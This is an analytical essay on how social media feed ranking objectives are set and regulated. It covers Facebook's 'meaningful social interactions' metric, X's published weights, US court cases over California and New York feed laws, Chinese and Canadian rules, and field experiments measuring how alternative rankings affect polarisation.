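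Facebook had another, less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. Metz, reporting for CNN Business from internal documents, found that the company put its plan together quickly that December.

The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for what people did with a post. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, whether it was friendly or insulting. Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

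Starting in 2017, Facebook weighted reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, a summary of a Washington Post report, quotes an employee's early warning that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

By the company's measures, the change did much of what it was meant to. Time spent fell, though Hagey and Horwitz don't give a figure. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

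Researchers inside the company traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. The metric was meant to bring friends and family together, but it promoted posts based on the expected reactions of people the original author might never have met.

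Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had changed their policies to suit the feed.

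These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Still, a party gains little by admitting that it became nastier, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* also cites supporting data from the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had risen and the angry reaction dominated many pages.

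Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. This evidence is weaker because the rise followed clashes over Catalan separatism that could explain it on their own. In response to the wider criticism, a Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

Facebook was slow to make corrections. A data scientist proposed limits on long reshare chains in April 2019. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the downstream term for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this helped curb false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it, but the change would still be judged by its effect on MSI, the metric it was meant to correct: "We wouldn't launch if there was a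 material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook did not announce wider tests of its move away from ranking political posts by predicted comments and shares until August 2021, more than a year later. It eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog note on the Washington Post's report, this had no effect on engagement.

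### Creators who know the formula

Creators on X can read its ranking formula, whereas publishers on Facebook had to guess Facebook's from their own traffic. After Twitter released code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that published code could help people game the ranking. X disclosed much more on 13 August 2026, when it published its working weights.

Mick now ends a thread on the latest release with long lists of what the formula rewards and penalises. Meanwhile, as a defence, X added labels in November for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. By early December, the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed. The code also refers to a check for "copy link bait", less than four months after the weight of 20 for copying a link became public. People may have been fishing for shares long before August, so publication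 isn't necessarily the cause.

X has also built, but not yet switched on, a rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes. X calls this "negativity", which fits what Facebook's researchers found about reshares.

A legislator who fixed a quality measure in statute would give creators years to learn how to game it. Letting the company revise the measure whenever they succeed would also let it revise the measure for its own benefit.

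### Rankers without hand-set weights

A rule about weights can apply only to a formula that has them, and X's still does. Its score is a weighted sum of a transformer's predictions, so a 30% rule could apply to those weights. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X said that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that it relies on the transformer instead, but "feature" here means an input that engineers design by hand, not a weight in the formula.

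The feed could still change a lot while the weights stayed the same. Elon Musk said in October that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). If the new models' predictions of viewing time vary more from post to post than the old ones' did, viewing time will have more influence on ranking, even at the same weight of 0.004. IBTimes UK called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

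The weights can also change quickly, because in the X code from May they are settings that staff can alter while the system is running, without installing new software. A published copy of the code therefore goes out of date easily. When X first published the current system in January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next major update took almost four months. In July, Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

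A company could also train a single model to order posts directly, for example to bring the most users back next month. Such a model might contain billions of internal numbers, none of which is "the weight on quality", so the 30% would have to mean something else.

The rule could apply to training, so that quality provides 30% of the reward the model learns from. This has the same problem of scale as the worked example. A model also learns little from a quality score it can't predict well, so it would mostly follow the other 70%.

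Alternatively, the rule could apply to the finished model's behaviour. A tester would collect pairs of posts that differ in quality but match in predicted engagement, and other pairs that differ only in predicted engagement. The tester would then measure how far each difference moves a post in the ranking. To match a 30/70 split, a difference in quality would have to move a post about 43% as far as an equal difference in engagement. This test would work for any kind of ranker, though closely matched real posts may be hard to find.

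The wording of a rule is even less informative when a language model ranks the posts. A company could comply on paper by instructing the model to give quality a weight of 30%. But the model wouldn't necessarily multiply anything by 0.3, and its ranking might depend more on how the rest of the instructions describe a good post. Only the resulting feeds would show whether the instruction had any effect.

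Unwanted preferences also become harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, noted in January that earlier versions of the code contained an explicit preference for Musk's posts. A learned ranker could have the same slant without any line of code mentioning Musk.

### Rules that are harder to absorb

This argument is stronger against rules on weights than against regulation in general. If a law bans watch time as an input, engineers can't restore it by rescaling. They would have to rebuild the information from other signals, such as clicks, and would probably lose some of it. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests this approach, since the regulator doesn't need to measure quality if it can make the competing task less rewarding. But the ban would have to cover training as well as live ranking, or watch time could return through predicted survey answers.

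Rules on outcomes don't depend on the formula. Suppose outside raters score a random sample of the posts that people see, and the average quality must be at least 0.6. If every post were like A or B in the worked example, posts like B would need to make up at least 53% of views, however the company changed its scales. Goodhart's law still applies, because the company can learn what the raters like. But the company no longer chooses how quality is measured, and the raters can change their questions without warning. The main limit is that such rules work only for outcomes that ranking can visibly change.

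The Facebook case also counts against the strongest form of the sceptical view, that a new objective leaves behaviour as it was. After the 2018 change, people spent less time on Facebook, traffic to the news site Topix fell by 53% in six months, and political parties rewrote their posts. The later change to the ranking of civic and health posts reduced false content in early tests. Changing the weights clearly affects behaviour, and the 2018 change went wrong because Facebook chose a poor measure and then defended it.

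A company's incentive to get around a rule also depends on how much the rule would hurt its business. Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped counting angry reactions, so a law requiring that change would have given it little reason to look for a way around it, whereas a rule that cut the time users spend on the platform by a tenth would give it a strong reason.

Companies may also overstate how much a change would hurt them. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. It agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost every US state. This suggests that the product was easier to change than Meta had claimed, though the new settings don't prove that teenagers now see different posts.

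## The view that the state should not choose the objective

Some people would oppose a law on ranking even more strongly if companies had no way around it, because a government that could set a feed's objective would influence which ideas people come across.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, has sued California and New York over their feed laws. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two large civil-liberties groups, sided with it in an earlier Supreme Court case about laws in Florida and Texas. But another such group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed briefs supporting California's law, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) explains.

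### Ranking as editorial judgement

The legal argument starts with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from election candidates they had criticised. The court held that editors decide what goes into a paper and how to treat public issues, whether fairly or not. It later ruled that the organisers of a Boston parade could exclude a group whose message they didn't share.

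NetChoice's *Complaint* (2024) against California places social media companies in the same tradition as editors and parade organisers. TikTok similarly argues, in a lawsuit quoted by Courthouse News, that a state cannot dictate how a platform ranks content, just as it cannot tell a newspaper "which articles to present or how to present them".

American courts treat a law that burdens lawful speech much like one that bans it, so a state that may not ban a post also may not order platforms to rank it so low that few people see it. The Stanford lawyer Daphne Keller makes this argument in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), rejecting the common claim that a law on ranking silences nobody because every post stays online. The Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues supports Keller's point, since moving a post a few places down made people much less likely to pick it.

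### Whose accuracy, and which divide?

Even an apparently uncontroversial goal like accuracy requires somebody to decide what is accurate. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the Covid-19 virus. It stopped that May, when the US government was openly looking into whether the virus had come from a laboratory. A government that had written the same judgement into law might have taken longer to reverse it, and would have had its own reputation to protect.

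Bridging favours whatever both sides can already accept, although it doesn't require anyone to rule on the truth. In 1961 Gallup asked Americans about the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. 22% approved of what they were doing and 61% disapproved. A feed that rewarded approval across that divide would probably have ranked posts supporting the riders lower. Thorburn and Ovadya want disagreement to continue, and a careful design might reward a well-argued minority view. A state that required bridging would still have to decide which divide to bridge, because a post that bridges political parties may not bridge religions or regions.

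Critics also worry about who will later hold the power to set the objective. In 2021, after the largest platforms had suspended Donald Trump, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas officials said they thought feeds were biased against conservatives. Whether or not they were right, the people writing the rules had a stake in the political balance of feeds. A law that let an agency define "quality" would give the same opportunity to whichever party won the next election.

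Ovadya's "platform democracy" would let citizens choose the objective instead of ministers. That would make the choice more legitimate, but if it became binding law, the government would still enforce it and could still influence how the process ran.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The Florida and Texas laws reached the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice had brought "facial" challenges, which attack a law as a whole instead of one particular use of it. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

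As guidance for further proceedings, the majority also said that Facebook and YouTube are expressing themselves when they remove, label or demote posts under their own content standards, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that made feeds favour posts with cross-party approval would come uncomfortably close to such interference.

But the majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what happens if an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. This open question matters a great deal for regulation because predictions of behaviour make up most of a ranking score like X's.

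### California's SB 976

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars a platform from giving an "addictive feed" to a user it knows is a minor unless a parent consents. The law defines such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. It exempts search results, private messages, and posts or creators that the user has expressly requested. Platforms must also let parents limit time on these feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day.

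SB 976 therefore restricts a ranking system's inputs but doesn't set its objective. A platform could still order a teenager's feed by time, by overall popularity, or by an accuracy score that is the same for every viewer.

NetChoice sued in November 2024 and mostly lost. Edward Davila, the federal trial judge, declined to block the feed rules because NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds the rules covered expressed anything. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, agreed in September 2025. Judge Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' revealed preferences. A feed's place depends on its design, so the companies would have to bring their own cases. In March 2026 the same court again criticised NetChoice for challenging a law too broadly, this time over California's design code for children's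 services, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026).

NetChoice did win on SB 976's limits on showing like counts to minors. American courts are much stricter with "content-based" laws, which depend on what speech communicates, than with "content-neutral" ones. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* reports that the Ninth Circuit found the like-count limits content-based and thought that voluntary filters could serve the same purpose. Davila had decided the opposite about like counts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*. He had also found that the definition of "addictive feeds" was not content-based.

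Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits in November 2025. Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In August 2026 Judge Davila rejected all three companies' requests to block the feed rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

The companies said their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that a formula, not the companies, determines what is interesting from the user's past behaviour, which makes the feed "merely a mirror". A feed can fill up with cat videos without anyone at the company thinking cats are good, whereas a company bans hate speech because people there have judged it to be bad.

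The companies also pointed out that their staff design the systems and chose to maximise engagement. Davila replied that they had not shown this choice to be expressive in itself. This is the part of the ruling that matters most for who may set a feed's objective. If it stands, a state that forbids ranking for engagement may not be restricting speech at all.

The mirror comparison works well for a formula made up only of predicted behaviour, but real feeds also use other signals. Davila treats moderation as a first stage that removes or demotes posts, and personalisation as a separate, later stage. Meta's lawyers saw no material difference between the two for free-speech purposes. They have a point when a company adds a quality score to the same sum as predicted likes, as Facebook did in its test with "worth your time" answers. This overlap hardly matters for SB 976, which removes personal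 data as an input but leaves quality scores alone. It would matter much more if a state used the same reasoning to defend a law that rewrote the whole formula.

The ruling may also give companies an odd incentive to build more of their own values into their feeds, because doing so moves a feed closer to the protected end of Nelson's spectrum. A platform that ranked purely by predicted clicks would have the weakest claim to protection.

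Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the decision a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that minors can still search. But YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and at that scale search is a poor substitute for recommendations when people don't know what they are looking for. Following creators would help, and the law allows feeds built from the creators a user follows.

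California may enforce the feed rules for now. Davila refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported in September that the companies had then asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the rules. California defended the law there on 6 October, arguing that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Davila's ruling was preliminary, and he noted that more facts could still show the rules to be unconstitutional. From January 2027, platforms must also follow state regulations on working out which users are minors.

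### New York's SAFE for Kids Act

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes much the same approach. The state's final rules, published in July 2026, set standards for age checks and parental consent (Hughes, 2026, *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*). They take effect on 25 January 2027. Before showing a personalised feed, a platform will have to establish that the user is at least 18 or get a parent's consent. Search results and feeds of accounts the user follows can fall outside the restriction. Platforms will also need separate consent to send minors notifications about restricted feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

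NetChoice asked a federal court in New York to block the rules on 23 November. Besides its argument about editorial judgement, it objects that adults will have to prove their age to keep a personalised feed, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The rules require platforms to offer an age check that doesn't need a government ID, and restrict what companies may do with the information. NetChoice says adults would still face a barrier to lawful speech. That burden would exist even if the ranking rule were neutral, because applying a law only to children requires some way to identify them.

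### China and Canada

China has gone further than any American state. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to uphold "mainstream" values, spread "positive energy", and show content that fits those values in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. They also forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state.

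Under the 2022 rules, large apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added switches to turn off personalisation, and companies registered their algorithms. There is much less evidence on how the rules affected what users see. In November 2024 China's internet regulator began a campaign against addictive recommendations and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. This suggests that the rules had not solved those problems, although Chinese regulators run such campaigns regularly.

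In 2018 Chinese regulators shut down a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, the company behind Douyin. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to build "core socialist values" into the company's technology, and said its team of content reviewers would grow from 6,000 to 10,000. Outsiders can't measure how far the ranking changed, but a company that fears closure has a strong reason to adopt the state's objective and much less reason to do only the minimum needed to comply. China's approach may therefore be harder to evade than a Western law, because the regulator has wide discretion and companies have little chance of defeating it in court. Critics find the approach dangerous for the same reason.

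Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, influence recommendations through orders about the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, meaning how easily people come across them. Under section 9.1(8) of the amended Broadcasting Act, those orders may not require "the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code".

The clause stops the CRTC from dictating code, but leaves room for it to order a result that a company can reach only by changing its code. In 2022 Ian Scott, then the head of the CRTC, told senators that he didn't want to manipulate the companies' algorithms himself, but wanted the companies to do so to produce a particular outcome.

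Canada also narrowed the power in 2023, when the government directed the CRTC not to regulate platforms over programmes made by social media creators. The policy therefore targets services such as Netflix and Spotify more than TikTok's feed. The goal is also fairly mild, since a Canadian programme can take any political position. But it is still a preference about content, and a foreign film-maker could reasonably complain that the state was pushing their work down the page. There is little evidence yet of how the law has affected recommendations.

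### Letting users choose the ranking

Many critics of state control don't want companies to have all the power either. One alternative is "middleware", independent services that rank or filter a platform's posts on the user's behalf. A newspaper, a church or a university could each offer a ranking, and users would pick one. The state might have to make platforms open their systems to these services, but it wouldn't have to decide what a good feed is. The EU's requirement that the largest platforms offer a non-profiled feed gives users less choice, because the platform still designs the alternative.

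Bluesky, a social network with a design similar to Twitter's, has worked this way since 2023. Anyone can run a feed. When a user opens it, Bluesky's servers request an ordered list of post identifiers from the feed's operator, then fetch and display the posts. The operator can use any objective it likes, from "newest posts about birds" to a bridging formula.

Bluesky users could choose from about 25,000 feeds when the network opened to the public in February 2024. This shows that many people will make feeds, but not that most users will leave the default. Few people on large platforms use the ranking controls they already have. Bluesky's users are also a poor guide to everyone else, since many joined because they were unhappy with a large network.

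Middleware has practical problems too. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Keller asked who would pay for the services and how they could rank posts by a user's friends without seeing the friends' private data. Every service would also need people who understand many languages and local disputes, and duplicating that expertise is expensive. The services also depend on platforms for access to data. In 2023, Block Party suspended its tool for filtering harassment on Twitter after Twitter sharply raised the price of access to its data.

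Middleware's effect on division is also uncertain because, as Ovadya warns, the feeds on offer may still reward divisive content. Middleware addresses who should choose a feed's objective, but it doesn't guarantee any particular result.

### Engagement is also a choice

Supporters of regulation reply that no feed is neutral to begin with. Companies chose to rank for engagement, and EPIC (2026) describes that choice as "content-agnostic", profitable for the companies and bad for users. If somebody has to pick an objective, an elected legislature may have a better claim to choose it than a company that sells advertising.

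This is a good answer to the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they want, but a weaker defence of government control. People who dislike one company's objective can at least try another app, whereas a law would apply to every app. That uniformity appeals to people who worry about competition, but it also makes a bad rule harder to escape.

The reply can help the companies in court. They themselves argued to Davila that their feeds were expressive, citing as evidence that people had chosen engagement as the objective. If the Ninth Circuit accepts this argument, a law against engagement ranking will look like a restriction on speech. If it sides with Davila, states will have more freedom to forbid that objective, but the ruling wouldn't entitle them to impose one of their own.

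### Which rules avoid the objection

The objection is much stronger against some rules than others, depending on what the state has to decide.

| Rule | What the state decides | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling of minors without a parent's consent | Which data a ranking may use | Weak, though age checks affect adults |
| A default feed based on users' stated preferences | That stated preferences count for more than clicks | Moderate |
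| Easier discovery of national programmes | Whose work deserves more attention | Moderate to strong |
| A minimum weight on bridging | Which groups have to approve | Strong |
| A minimum weight on accuracy | Who judges what is true | Very strong |

American law is unlikely to treat required bridging as content-neutral. A defender of bridging could argue that it belongs higher up the table because its formula looks only at who approves of a post, not at the post's topic or opinion. But in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a system that let officials charge more for a march if they expected a hostile crowd. It held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral basis for regulation, and a bridging score is based almost entirely on such reactions. Companies can still adopt bridging voluntarily, and the same constitutional principle would protect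 them if a government tried to stop them.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to rules on inputs, but their effects aren't neutral. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. A legislator who wanted that result could vote for a rule that never mentioned it. The like-count ruling also shows that a rule about design can be content-based when it stops a platform from showing a particular fact.

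Such rules can also be blunt. Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, compare a children's education service that tracks completed lessons to choose the next exercise with a social network that tracks every pause to keep people scrolling. Both draw conclusions from behaviour, so a ban on using behavioural data would affect them equally. California and New York reduce this problem by covering only certain feeds, but within those feeds they treat helpful and harmful uses of someone's history alike. A company that complies also still decides what to maximise with the data it can use.

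A rule based on users' stated preferences, like Minnesota's failed bill, goes further towards setting an objective but leaves most of the value judgements to users. The state would still decide that considered answers matter more than impulses, and the company would still write the survey questions. But as long as the state had no control over those questions, an official could do little with such a law to bury an opponent's posts.

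## Whether a different objective changes what people see and think

Who sets a feed's objective matters only if different objectives affect users differently. Since 2020 researchers have tested whether they do on real users, sometimes with a platform's help and sometimes with browser extensions that reorder a feed as it loads. A new ranking reliably changes what people see. Any effect on what they think is small and seems to depend on which posts the ranking moves.

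Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which 0 is very cold, 50 is neutral and 100 is very warm. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 degrees.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics ran three experiments with Meta's cooperation. Each lasted three months and involved about 23,000 Facebook users who had agreed to take part.

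In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), much the same team removed reshared posts from the feed. People then saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

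None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation.

The chronological-feed result later led to a dispute. After the November vote, Meta took emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, which altered the normal feed used as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that the measures reduced misinformation in the comparison group. They worried that readers would credit Facebook's everyday algorithm with keeping misinformation down.

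The experiment assigned people at random, so it is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the feed Meta ran that autumn. It is weaker evidence of how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's usual one. The 70% rise in posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook may partly reflect the emergency measures.

The Meta experiments are also a weak test of new objectives, because two of them cut a type of content from the feed and the third showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them. Switching to a chronological feed also had effects that could cancel each other out, such as showing people more political content but less uncivil content.

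### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement ranking chose. They had found almost no earlier evidence on whether users wanted the posts such a ranking picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead would make the feed less angry and hostile, but it might also show users more posts from their own political side. A law like Minnesota's failed bill might therefore make feeds more pleasant without exposing people to a wider range of views.

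That audit compared posts and did not track opinions over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tracked opinions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned, for about seven weeks. Some people kept their usual feed and others had to switch, so the team could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and turning it off for people who had.

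News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds but 11% in algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. Posts in algorithmic feeds had, on average, almost five times as many likes. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

Turning the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Among people switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who were switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift to the right was 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarisation did not change.

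Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they find through the algorithm. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

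If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have found no effect because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. A law that moved existing users to a chronological feed might then do less than one that governed what new users see first.

The evidence for the difference is not very strong, though. Only 1,206 people in the sample had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They had rejected X's default, so they may react differently from most users. The results held up after adjustments for age, education and similar traits, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality differences could still contribute.

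### Moving hostile posts down

X built its algorithm to keep people engaged, so we can learn little from the experiment about an algorithm with a social aim. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned a political science definition of anti-democratic attitudes into a score for posts. People shown a mock feed with high-scoring posts lower down felt about 0.25 standard deviations less animosity towards the other party. The result was the same whether human raters or a language model scored the posts.

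Some of the same researchers then tried the idea on X in July and August 2024, using a browser extension to reorder people's feeds (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

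The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people finished it. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what people saw. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen, compared with control group | −91% | +23% |
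| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Plausible range (95% confidence interval) | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

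Affective polarisation in the United States has risen slowly for decades, and Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects they measured with about three years of that change. The comparison gives a sense of scale but makes the effects sound longer-lasting than anyone has shown. The final survey came one day after the experiment, and the effect on anger had disappeared by then. The confidence intervals also almost reach zero.

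A 91% cut in hostile posts and a 23% increase moved feelings by about the same amount, which is also a little odd. This may be because the extra posts, which came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics, had a stronger effect than the posts people usually saw.

Chenyan Jia, who co-led both projects, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team removed nothing, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But people saw 91% fewer of these posts, which supports Keller's point that, for a law on speech, heavy demotion is close to a ban.

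The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The final version, which *Science* published in November 2025, did find less time spent on X and fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A platform that adopted the change might therefore lose some engagement.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

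The most ambitious test so far is the field experiment by Stray and colleagues. Their browser extension changed participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time, between September 2024 and February 2025. They assigned 2,729 people to a control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 people to each of five new rankings. Three of the rankings won a competition among research teams. The organisers chose the other two, which use Jigsaw's classifiers and which Jigsaw helped fund.

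- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by Jigsaw's positive traits, so despite its name it rewards deliberation.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for the negative traits.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
- *Diverse Approval* relies on a language model's guesses about what both parties would value. A post needs at least 3 out of 5 from each side, and its score is the lower of the two ratings.
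- *Add News* inserts posts from reliable outlets, up to 15% of what the person sees in a day.

The two rankings that only reordered the feed changed it substantially, moving a typical post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. Both rankings were also meant to reward nuance, but the researchers dropped that trait after finding that the classifier mostly picked out long comments. A company legally required to reward nuance could easily have ended up with longer comments instead.

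An index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations for all five rankings taken together. The index combined the thermometer with questions about being friends with people from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40.

The separate results varied a lot. In the table below, an asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

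| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
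| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

**Polarisation.** All five estimates point the same way, but only two rankings had a significant effect on their own. The combined result, with a p-value of about 0.02, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and with that many tests a few are likely to look significant by luck. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The thermometer result alone is not significant even at the usual 5% level. But the estimate is close to what similar experiments have found. Piccardi and colleagues measured about 2 degrees, and an earlier experiment, in which Facebook users were asked to subscribe to news from the other side, measured about 1.

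About half of the improvement seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other one. This may still be welcome, but it isn't quite what most people understand by reduced polarisation.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and *Challenging Stereotypes* removed other posts to make room. People may have missed the removed posts or found the new political posts unpleasant.

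Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension recorded an average of only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so time on Facebook fell by about 7% and time on X rose by about 11%.

Stray and colleagues present these as averages over all five rankings, but they probably describe just two. Their supplementary results give almost exactly the same numbers for the two *Uprank* rankings alone, and a simple average of the five estimates for X would be about 0.13 minutes. The statistical model is a likely cause, because it compares people only with others who enrolled and started on the same dates. It gives most of the control group the September start of the two *Uprank* rankings, so people assigned to the other three, which began in October, have almost nobody to be compared with. The separate estimates in the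 table are a better guide, and they show that one of the five rankings made people spend less time on X.

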